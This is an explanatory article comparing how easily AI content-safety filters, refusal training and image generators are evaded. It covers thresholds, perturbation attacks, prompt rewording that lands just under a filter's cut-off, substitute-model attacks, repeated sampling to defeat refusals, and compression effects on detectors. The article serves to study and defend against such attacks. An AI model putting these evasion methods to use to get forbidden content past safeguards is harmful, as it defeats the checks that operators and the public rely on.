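# Content filters and generators: which is easier to evade, and which is updated more often

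## What is a content filter, and what does it mean to evade one?

Companies that let the public generate text or pictures with AI usually run more than one model. The generator produces the text or picture. A content filter is a separate classifier (a model that sorts its input into categories). Its score for a request or an output determines whether the system allows it. Developers use filters to block sexual images, help with weapons or cyberattacks, encouragement of self-harm, and whatever else their usage policies forbid. Evading a filter means getting such material past it.

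### From request to delivery

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes what happens when a ChatGPT user uploads a photograph and asks for an altered version. Before the image generator receives anything, a language model checks the request against the company's policies and refuses if the request breaks them. A second model, the "safety reasoning model", then checks the user's words and the photograph, and can stop the job. If both checks pass, the generator makes the picture, and the second model checks it before the user sees it.

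The picture carries C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks matter when the user posts the picture on another platform that runs its own checks. In Sora 2, OpenAI's video system, the generator and the platform are one product, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and comments among the things its filters score. Sora 2's output check is meant to catch violations when someone has already evaded the input check.

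How often the safety layers block a prompt depends heavily on its subject. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out forbidden images and ran them through the whole image system. With one of the two models in the release, 77.0 percent of the prompts produced a harmless picture, the safety layers blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The safety layers blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, while 10.4 percent produced a harmless picture and 0.52 percent a forbidden one. Of the violent prompts, 83.1 percent produced a harmless picture, 16.3 percent were blocked, and 0.64 percent produced a forbidden picture. An automated grader assigned the labels, and the prompts were much harsher than ordinary traffic, so the 1.09 percent figure is not the rate at which real users get forbidden images.

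A text request, such as asking a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical, takes a similar route. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure OpenAI Service runs a group of classifiers over both the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The defence pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that pair with a single classifier that scores each stretch of the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless without the question.

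Refusal training makes the generator, which sits between the input and output filters, decline certain requests, so a chatbot may refuse the chemistry question even if no filter flags it. Image systems can also rely on a chat model's refusals. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes ChatGPT refusing, in some contexts, to write prompts for the image model, alongside prompt classifiers and blocklists.

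Developers can measure refusals separately from filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse as distinct layers. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal training can produce too few refusals or too many, so OpenAI reports progress on Astra as both fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals. A filter gives the operator a score to compare with a cut-off, whereas a refusal is ordinary text with no separate score.

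A block doesn't have to end the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, it goes to a less capable model instead. This is usually called fallback.

### Scores and thresholds

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model for text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its outputs as an overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, and a score for each category. The scores run from 0 to 1, and in the example in OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

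A filter's score is of little use until someone picks a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Different filters also use different scales. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the filters around image generators, ran one text filter with a threshold of 0.5 and another with 9.0131.

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public code, shows the mechanism with very few parts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the source code:

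1. The generator makes a picture from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in one shared space, turns the picture into a long list of numbers (a vector).
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored vectors, each of which stands for a forbidden concept. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way.
4. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black image.

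Three further vectors represent depictions of children. When a picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers the other thresholds, which makes it more likely to block the picture.

Wherever the threshold sits, the filter makes two kinds of error. A false positive is allowed content that the filter blocks, and a false negative is forbidden content that it lets through. For a threshold $\tau$, the false-positive rate is a plain count:

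$$\text{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{allowed items that score } \tau \text{ or more}}{\text{all allowed items}}$$

The table uses invented numbers for a single filter that scores 1,000 allowed requests and 100 forbidden ones.

| Threshold | Allowed requests blocked (false positives) | Forbidden requests let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 of 1,000 | 2 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 40 of 1,000 | 8 of 100 |
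| 0.7 | 10 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 1,000 | 45 of 100 |

Each row shows the same filter with a different threshold. At 0.7, the filter blocks 30 fewer harmless requests than at 0.5 but lets through 12 more forbidden ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once would take a better filter, because moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

The tradeoff looks worse on real traffic, where forbidden requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are forbidden. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter catches 920 of those 1,000 but also blocks about 40,000 harmless requests, so roughly 98 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. At 0.9, it blocks only about 1,000 harmless requests but lets 450 forbidden ones through.

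This is why operators aim for very low false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues use two classifiers. The first takes little compute, runs on all traffic, and passes about a tenth of it to the second, which is stricter. The first can flag harmless traffic more often because its flag only triggers a check by the second. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

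Some filters are hard to tune this way. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were zero or one. When the test allowed only 1 percent false positives, the filter kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

At their default settings, real filters differ widely in how many harmful prompts they miss and how many harmless ones they block. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, with no attempt at disguise. Based on the reported rates, LlamaGuard missed about 17 harmful prompts and blocked about 25 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service missed about 96 and blocked about 21. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used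 as a filter, missed about 4 and blocked about 58. PromptGuard flagged all 834 prompts. The harmless prompts that were blocked included a request for a tutorial on the recent history of bomb technology.

Filters can also make stranger errors. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blacked out 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden. OpenAI warns that a chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag, because the chatbot often discusses what it is refusing.

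Published error rates can also be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked the results of a simple text-similarity classifier with a reported false-positive rate of 50 percent and found that the true count was 23 of 1,500, or 1.5 percent. The software had interpolated between thresholds instead of counting the false positives.

The person who sets a filter's threshold does not have to be the person who trained the filter. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, customers can choose the severity at which blocking starts, but only approved customers can turn the filters off.

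### What counts as evasion

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, defines evasion as manipulating input data to get past a trained classifier at test time, meaning after training has finished. Manipulated content evades a content filter only if it changes the filter's verdict from "block" to "allow" and keeps the meaning that made it forbidden. Painting over a forbidden photograph in solid grey is not evasion, because nothing forbidden remains and the filter is correct to allow it.

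How much of the content an attacker must preserve depends on what the attacker wants. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separate several cases in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, two of which matter most here. In a content-preserving attack, the attacker starts from one particular item. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must show that match, and someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a person must keep that person recognisable. In a content-constrained attack, the attacker has far more freedom because any item of the right kind will do, as when a user wants some forbidden picture from a generator and doesn't care which.

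Neither attacker needs the change to be invisible, although much research on adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to alter a model's output) assumes that a person must not notice them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the boxing fans will willingly watch a cropped picture.

Xin and colleagues build both conditions into their test for text systems. Write $P$ for the prompt, $G$ for the forbidden goal, and 0 for a filter's verdict of "harmless". An attack succeeds only if

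$$\mathsf{Filter}(P)=0,\quad \mathsf{Filter}(\mathsf{LLM}(P))=0,\quad \mathsf{Judge}(G,\mathsf{LLM}(P))=1.$$

The first two terms require that the prompt and the answer both pass the filter. The last requires a judge, GPT-4 in the paper's tests, to find that the answer still serves the forbidden goal. Leaving out the judge inflates the results. With one attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 76 percent of attempts passed OpenAI's moderation service at both ends, but the judge rated only 38 percent of all the model's answers harmful. So for at least half of the attempts that passed, the judge did not rate the answer harmful.

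Disguising both the request and the answer to get past a filter can make the assistant noticeably worse, though how much worse varies with the technique. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such techniques on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one technique and 49 percent with the other.

A gap in a filter's coverage is different from evasion. All 17 concepts in the Stable Diffusion filter were sexual, so pictures of gore passed without anyone having to evade the filter.

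### Inspectable and hidden filters

Attackers differ in how much they know about the filter. With an inspectable filter, the attacker has the model itself, can run it privately as often as they like, and can compute which changes to an input would lower its score. Gilmer and colleagues use the standard term for this, whitebox. With a hidden filter, the blackbox case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the verdicts, perhaps a limited number of times.

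Commercial systems fall at various points in between. One developer's forum post, *API Issue*, reproduces the error that OpenAI's image service returned after a block. The error gives the stage (output) and the category (sexual) but no score. OpenAI's moderation service reveals more because it returns scores, but a contributor to another thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, complains that developers have to guess the score at which content is flagged.

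Secrecy protects a filter less than its developers might hope. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which studied an older family of classifiers, found that an attacker who doesn't know the exact decision rule can train a substitute on similar data and use it to reliably evade the real classifier. Stable Diffusion's developers published their filter's code but tried to hide the words for its forbidden concepts by storing them only as vectors. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly by guessing.

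### Easier than what?

The claim that filters are easier to evade than generators can mean at least three things, and whether it is true depends on the meaning.

The comparison may be between a filter and the generator's own refusals. Both are meant to block the same forbidden answers, and an attacker on a deployed system usually has to beat both. Many published jailbreak results give success rates against a model with no filter, which measure only how well the refusals hold up.

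The comparison may also be about perturbations, which are small computed changes to an input. A perturbation succeeds against a classifier if it flips a verdict, but against a generator it has to spoil a whole output. People who want to spoil a generator's output are often defending something. For example, a photographer may add a perturbation to her pictures so that image generators can't copy or edit them properly.

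The remaining comparison is between detecting machine-made images and making them. A detector is used to determine where a picture came from, whereas a content filter checks whether policy allows it. A generated picture of a kitten is synthetic but harmless, while a real news photograph of a massacre may break a platform's rules. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows how little the two tasks overlap. It tested OpenAI's and Microsoft's content filters on four kinds of text prompt, including requests to analyse a possible deepfake and to make a face look more photographic. Neither filter flagged any of the prompts, and Microsoft's gave every one a severity of zero.

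## Why is a classifier's decision easier to change than a generator's output?

The usual explanation is that an attacker has to control fewer numbers to change a classifier's decision. A filter reduces a whole request or picture to one score, and the system acts only on which side of a threshold that score falls, so the attacker just has to move the score across the threshold. An image generator outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. To get a different picture of their choosing, an attacker has to change most of those numbers at once and keep them consistent with each other.

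*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the first half of this argument to filters that check image prompts. A typical one works much like Stable Diffusion's filter, but checks the prompt's vector instead of the picture's. The attacker looks for a rewording that keeps the forbidden meaning but falls just on the permitted side of the threshold. Each attempt returns "allow" or "block", which helps the attacker locate the threshold, and one success is enough. The paper proposes a defence that edits the harmful part out of the picture instead of refusing, to deprive the attacker of this signal. Some signal remains, because the attacker can still see whether the picture shows what they wanted.

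Rewording a prompt to evade a filter is useful only if the generator still produces the forbidden image. A stable generator therefore helps the attacker, because a small change in wording that flips the filter's decision will barely alter the image.

### A linear example

The simplest possible filter multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

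A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$. Suppose all the weights have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can raise or lower each colour value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

If the attacker flips a coin for each value, most of the 150,528 contributions cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) movement of the score is

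$$\varepsilon w \sqrt{n}.$$

If the attacker knows the weights, there is no need for a coin. To lower the score, they lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. Now nothing cancels, and the score moves by

$$\varepsilon w n.$$

The ratio between the two is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388. Both changes alter every colour value by exactly the same amount.

In an invented example, a random change of one brightness level out of 255 typically moves the score by 0.001, while the aligned change moves it by 0.388. The aligned change lowers a forbidden picture's score from 0.85 to about 0.46, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Ordinary camera noise would practically never do this, because it is unrelated to the weights.

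### What the linear picture leaves out

The figure of 388 is the attacker's best case. With unequal weights, the ratio is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which can be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. If only 100 of the values had nonzero weights, all equal in size, the ratio would be 10.

Real filters aren't linear, so the best direction changes as the picture changes. Attackers with access to the model take many small steps, recomputing the direction after each one and trimming the total change to stay within a limit. Attackers without access have to estimate the direction from the filter's verdicts or from a substitute model. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so an attacker on a text filter swaps whole words or phrases, and each swap may damage the meaning.

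A larger gap in the argument is that the same arithmetic applies to generators. Each colour value in a generator's output also depends on the generator's input. If that dependence were linear with equal-sized weights, an attacker could move any single output value 388 times as far as random noise would. The picture as a whole is protected because each output value has its own weights. When two sets of weights are unrelated, a change aligned with one set acts on the other like random noise. An attacker who wants one particular picture has to find a single perturbation that works for a great many sets of weights.

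An attacker who only wants to ruin the picture has a much easier job, because any failure will do. One example is the photographer who perturbs her photos to stop generators from editing them. The one-score argument is therefore a good reason to expect that steering a generator is harder than flipping a filter's verdict, but a weaker reason to expect that spoiling the generator's output is harder. Most of the experiments on image generators measure how well an attack spoils the output.

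Anyone attacking a generator must decide when an output counts as spoiled. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that an attack on a classifier has a clear objective, while success against a diffusion model is hard to measure. For edited photographs, researchers use several scores for quality and similarity, which don't always agree.

### Generators that work directly on pixels

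Most of this research uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the model is given pictures mixed with random noise of various strengths and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. SDEdit, a common method for editing an existing photo, adds some noise to the photo and has the model remove it, usually guided by a text prompt.

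Many popular generators, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. An encoder first compresses the photo into a smaller set of numbers called a latent, the denoiser works on the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Pixel diffusion models skip the encoder and denoise the picture itself.

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, noticed that earlier work on protective perturbations had attacked only latent models. They tested three latent models and three pixel models. For each model, they computed perturbations to make the denoiser predict the noise badly, changing each colour value by at most 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. They then edited the clean and perturbed pictures with SDEdit and compared the results. They used 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits for some models, and a sample from the ImageNet photo collection for the others.

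Their main quality measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which estimates how much a set of pictures differs from a reference set, so a higher score means worse quality.

| Model | Denoises | FID, clean pictures | FID, limit of 4 levels | FID, limit of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 226 |
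| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The weakest perturbation did far more harm to every latent model than the strongest did to any pixel model. Xue and Chen also tried two more advanced attacks on pixel models, one of which works back through the whole editing process, and found that neither succeeded, though they give example pictures for these attacks instead of scores.

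The number of inputs doesn't explain the difference. Guided Diffusion edited pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 196,608 colour values. In the linear example, that many inputs would give an attacker an advantage of about 443, but Guided Diffusion's FID rose by only one point.

The perturbations had some effect on the pixel models' edits, but the edits still looked good. On a measure of structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, Guided Diffusion's edits fell from 0.66 to 0.57 under the strongest perturbation, and DeepFloyd's second stage fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell much further, from 0.68 to 0.34.

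### Why the encoder is the weak part

In an earlier paper, *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), including Chen, had already found that the encoder amplifies the perturbation before it reaches the denoiser. They measured how much three existing image-protection methods changed the pixels and how much they changed the latent. On a common scale, the change in the latent could be ten times as large.

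They then encoded a protected picture and decoded it straight away, without the denoiser. The result already had the blurs or coloured patterns that appeared in the full edit, so most of the damage was there before any denoising.

The more direct test was to skip the encoder and perturb the latent itself. Even with a limit nearly ten times the one for pixels, the denoiser's noise predictions stayed reasonable. Results in *Pixel is a Barrier* also suggest that the encoder is easier to attack than the denoiser. PhotoGuard, a protection method that Xue and Chen aimed only at the encoder, raised the FID of edits from 166 to 375. AdvDM, which is designed to increase the denoiser's error, raised it to 297.

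Why would a denoiser resist a perturbation that an encoder amplifies? Xue and Chen's explanation is that the denoiser always receives its input mixed with random noise, and training has made it robust to noise of many strengths. In symbols, a pixel model's denoiser gets

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise takes over. The encoder gets the photo with no noise added.

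The linear example shows that the noise can't simply be drowning out the perturbation. Put the colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, so that 16 levels come to about 0.125, and set $\bar\alpha_t$ to 0.5. The noise in each value is then typically eight times as large as the perturbation. But in a linear score with 150,528 inputs, a perfectly aligned perturbation gains a factor of 388 relative to the noise, so it still moves the score about 49 times as far. If the explanation is right, most of the effect must come from how training changes the denoiser, rather than from the amount of noise. Xue and Chen didn't isolate the effect of training, and they call for more rigorous study of the mechanism.

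*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* seems at first to contradict this. It attacked each component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn by pushing the component's output as far as possible from its normal value. By most measures, the most damaging attack targeted blocks inside the denoiser. That attack raised the FID from 167.9 to 206.3, while the attack on the encoder raised it only to 172.5.

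Two details make the conflict smaller than it looks. The attack on the denoiser still changed the photo's pixels, so its perturbation passed through the encoder first and would have benefited from any amplification there. The encoder attack was also weak, since random noise of the same maximum size did more damage, with an FID of 179.0. That is hard to reconcile with PhotoGuard's results unless this attack was a poor way to exploit the encoder. On another latent model, InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack did more damage than the denoiser attack by FID and by three measures of similarity. The encoder looks like the easiest target in most latent models, but these results don't rule out the denoiser as a weak point.

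### Can anyone break a pixel model?

*Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024), a survey of the field, treats the failure of direct attacks in the latent space as a demonstration that denoisers are robust. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than that, because a better attack may later succeed, as one apparently did against pixel models.

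Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, report an attack that disrupts SDEdit on pixel models. It targets the features in the middle of the denoiser's network instead of trying to increase the denoiser's final error. The usual denoiser, a U-Net, resembles an encoder joined to a decoder, so even a model without a separate encoder has something like one inside. The method adds noise to the original and the altered picture, runs both through the denoiser, and adjusts the altered picture to push the two sets of middle features apart. A constraint keeps the altered picture close to the original.

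Shih and colleagues also make their changes in the latent space of an unrelated autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) rather than pixel by pixel, which keeps the altered picture looking natural. In slides on the work, Peng, Liao and colleagues conclude that pixel models resist "pixel-level" perturbations but are susceptible to "perceptual-level" ones.

This doesn't contradict Xue and Chen's measurements, but it limits what we can conclude from them. Xue and Chen found that pixel models resisted the attacks that broke latent models, under a strict cap on how far any colour value could move. Shih and colleagues instead constrained the image's overall fidelity to the original, and their main study covered editing without a text prompt. Pixel models therefore seem harder to disrupt than latent ones, but nobody has shown that they are safe from disruption.

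A perturbation that changes a generator's output may not change it the way the person who added it intended. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that protective perturbations can make an edit follow the editor's prompt more closely. The proposed reason is that the perturbation gives the model more freedom to alter the picture, and the prompt guides those changes. When this happens, the photographer is worse off than with no protection. An attacker trying to evade a filter doesn't need this kind of control over the result, because the attack succeeds once the filter's score crosses the threshold.

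### Classifiers built from generators

If generators are harder to fool, one could try using a generator as the classifier. An ordinary classifier learns to map a picture directly to a label, while a generative classifier scores how well each possible label explains the picture and picks the best.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built one from a diffusion model that accepts a label as a hint. It works like this:

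1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each label, have the model predict the noise on the assumption that the label is correct, and measure the error.
3. Repeat at different noise strengths and average the errors.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

Writing $L_y$ for the average error under label $y$, and treating all labels as equally likely beforehand, the probability of a label is approximately

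$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{-L_k}}.$$

With only two labels, and invented errors of 2.0 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", the picture is a cat with probability 0.73.

Chen and colleagues tested their classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten everyday classes, against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the classifier still labelled 75.67 percent of the images correctly, 4.77 percentage points more than the best ordinary classifier trained on adversarial examples. The gap grew to more than 30 points for kinds of perturbation the ordinary classifiers hadn't been trained on. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that a classifier built from Stable Diffusion was also robust to strong attacks, even without training aimed at robustness.

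These results complicate the simple one-score argument. A generative classifier also makes a single decision, and an attacker still only needs to push one label's error below another's. If it is harder to fool anyway, then how a model computes its score matters too, not just the number of scores. A generative classifier's score averages many noise predictions, each covering the whole picture.

A generative design alone doesn't make a classifier robust, however. Chen and colleagues' classifier also beat earlier generative classifiers by more than 30 points on the unfamiliar perturbations. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal diffusion model would make a perfectly robust classifier under the usual limits on perturbations. Real models fall short of this, so they added a step before classification that nudges the picture towards ones to which the model assigns a higher probability.

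Stronger attacks have also cut some of the robustness that researchers credited to diffusion models. One popular defence, a form of purification, uses a diffusion model only to clean a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29 percent under earlier attacks, and Chen and colleagues lowered it to 44.53 percent with a better one. They observed that the perturbation couldn't make the diffusion model turn the picture into one of a different class, but some of the perturbation survived the cleaning and fooled the classifier. This is about as close as the evidence comes to a side-by-side test of the two kinds of model, and the classifier was easier to fool.

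The same defence is a reason for caution about the robustness of diffusion models in general. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites a later evaluation that put the defence's accuracy at 16.8 percent once the evaluators controlled the model's randomness. Randomness can hide the best direction of attack without removing it. Xue and colleagues had suggested that the denoiser's random inputs might explain why it is hard to fool, so some of its apparent robustness could come from the same effect.

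These results have limited practical value for content filters. Sorting tiny pictures into ten classes such as cats and ships is much simpler than recognising sexual or violent material in any picture a user might upload. The tests also capped the size of the perturbation, but someone evading a content filter can exceed that limit. And a generative classifier needs a lot of computation, because its basic form runs the diffusion model for every label at several noise strengths. Chen and colleagues reduced this computation by redesigning the network to handle all the labels in one pass.

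### A refusal is a decision too

None of this shows that a chatbot's refusals are harder to defeat than a filter. The one-score argument contrasts a classifier's yes-or-no verdict with a generator's large output, but a refusal is also a yes-or-no verdict, made inside the generator. When a user requests a dangerous recipe, the language model starts either to help or to decline, so it sorts requests into two groups as a filter does, without a separate classifier.

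We can write a chatbot's decision to refuse as a score $r(x)$, the probability that it refuses request $x$. The attacker wants to rephrase $x$ to lower $r(x)$ without changing the request's meaning, which is the same problem an attacker faces with a filter. If the chatbot accepts pictures, the attacker can also adjust a large number of colour values, and the reasoning behind the linear example applies to $r(x)$ as much as to any filter's score.

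An attacker who wants a recipe that the model is trained to refuse only has to get the model past the decision to refuse. The model's own skill then keeps the answer coherent, so the attacker doesn't have to control every word, and the length of the output gives no protection. The difficulty of steering a generator matters when the attacker wants something it wouldn't otherwise produce. In a jailbreak, the model can usually produce the answer already, and only its training to refuse prevents it.

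The experiments on image generators don't show how easily a generator can be jailbroken, because Xue and Chen measured whether a perturbation ruins an edit. A jailbreaker wants the generator to work properly and comply with the request. A denoiser could be impossible to disrupt and still draw whatever a cleverly worded prompt described.

Refusals do differ from filters, in ways that both help and hinder an attacker. A model can start answering and then decline partway through, so the attacker may have to avoid a refusal more than once. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. If a model complied with a request 2 percent of the time, and the attempts were independent, sending it 50 times would give about a 64 percent chance of at least one answer. An input filter with a fixed threshold would normally classify the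 request the same way all 50 times.

Tests on language systems are needed to show whether the classifier or the generator is easier to evade in practice. A fair test would use the same forbidden requests against both, and attackers would put equal effort into each.

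## What does lossy processing do to a filter's verdict and to the picture?

Most experiments with adversarial perturbations give the model the exact picture that the attacker computed. Pictures online rarely stay intact, because messaging apps compress them, websites shrink them, and users crop and re-save them. These transformations are lossy, meaning they permanently discard information. A filter's verdict depends on one score, so a loss that no viewer notices can still flip the verdict in either direction.

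### How JPEG works

JPEG, a very common format for photographs, saves space by storing fine detail less exactly. Compression goes like this:

1. The encoder splits the picture into one channel for brightness and two for colour, and often shrinks the colour channels.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. It rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 frequency coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern, ranging from a flat tone through broad stripes to a fine checkerboard.
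4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file, with no further loss.

To display the picture, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and turns the coefficients back into pixels. A coefficient $c$ with step size $q$ therefore comes back as

$$\hat c = q\cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

A lower quality setting makes the steps larger. Fine patterns generally get larger steps than coarse ones because people notice errors in them less.

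Suppose the step is 16 and an attacker's perturbation adds 3 to a coefficient. What happens next depends on where the coefficient started.

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 (original) | 7.06 | 7 | 112 |
| 116 (perturbed) | 7.25 | 7 | 112 |
| 118 (original) | 7.38 | 7 | 112 |
| 121 (perturbed) | 7.56 | 8 | 128 |

In the upper pair, both versions round to 112, which removes the perturbation. In the lower pair, the perturbation pushes the coefficient past 120, where the rounded value changes, so the difference grows from 3 to 16. A viewer would struggle to notice either result. A change in one coefficient changes each pixel's brightness by at most a quarter as much, so a difference of 16 changes no pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255.

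If coefficients were spread evenly, rounding would erase the perturbation for 13 out of 16 starting values and turn it into a jump of 16 for the other 3. The average change would still be 3, so for these coefficients rounding concentrates the perturbation into fewer, larger jumps without shrinking it on average.

Fine patterns, by contrast, have coefficients close to zero in most blocks of a photograph, and a step of 16 turns anything between −8 and 8 into zero. If an attacker raises such a coefficient from 1 to 4, compression erases the change. *FAIR* (2026), which proposes a way to train detectors of generated pictures, describes compression as a low-pass filter that destroys fine texture. It also notes that heavy compression adds visible edges where the 8-by-8 blocks meet.

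### Two opposite effects

Compression may erase a perturbation that an attacker has hidden in the fine patterns of a forbidden picture, and so restore the right verdict. But if the classifier relies on fine patterns too, compression removes its evidence, while a person still sees the same scene.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reports both effects in a test of three detectors of generated pictures. The detectors pass a picture through a generator's autoencoder and measure how much it changes. Generated pictures usually change less than photographs do. The test used 300 generated and 100 real pictures and measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

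Perturbations of at most 3 or 4 levels per colour value reduced the detectors to guessing or worse. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, then raised their scores slightly because it distorted the perturbations, but the harm from heavier compression outweighed that gain. Compression made the detectors worse on unperturbed pictures. Perturbed fakes generally still passed for real after compression or blurring.

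### Detectors before and after compression

*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared the accuracy of five detectors on pictures from 20 generated-image collections, saved at different JPEG qualities. The detectors were not retrained for the compressed pictures. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on fakes, so guessing gives 50 percent.

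| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 9.9 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 8.7 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 74.7 | 16.6 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 2.4 |

CuRe is the paper's own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation, but its results suggest that a detector can be accurate without relying on the details that JPEG destroys. Resizing also barely affected CuRe, with accuracy staying between 92.2 and 92.9 percent at every scale.

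GAPL and DDA look sturdier in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), averaging 91.7 and 90.6 percent over fourteen settings of compression, resizing and blur. The paper's own detector averaged 92.1 percent, but it fell behind both when pictures were shrunk to half size or JPEG quality went below 80. It led on enlarged pictures, staying above 95 percent at double size while GAPL dropped to 88.2. A high average can therefore hide a weaker result at the setting a platform uses.

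Milder processing can also make detectors much less reliable. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a single resize and JPEG re-save, or a mild blur, lowered the trained detectors' scores in its tests by 19 to 27 points.

How much processing degrades a detector depends largely on what the detector relies on. In *RA-Det* (2026), detectors that look for local pixel artefacts degraded more under both JPEG and blur than one built on the general features of a large vision model. One of the artefact-based detectors, NPR, was the best at detecting pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in *TextRich* (2026), but JPEG hurt it more than the other two kinds of processing did. The detector that performs best on intact files may therefore be a poor choice for files that have been processed during sharing.

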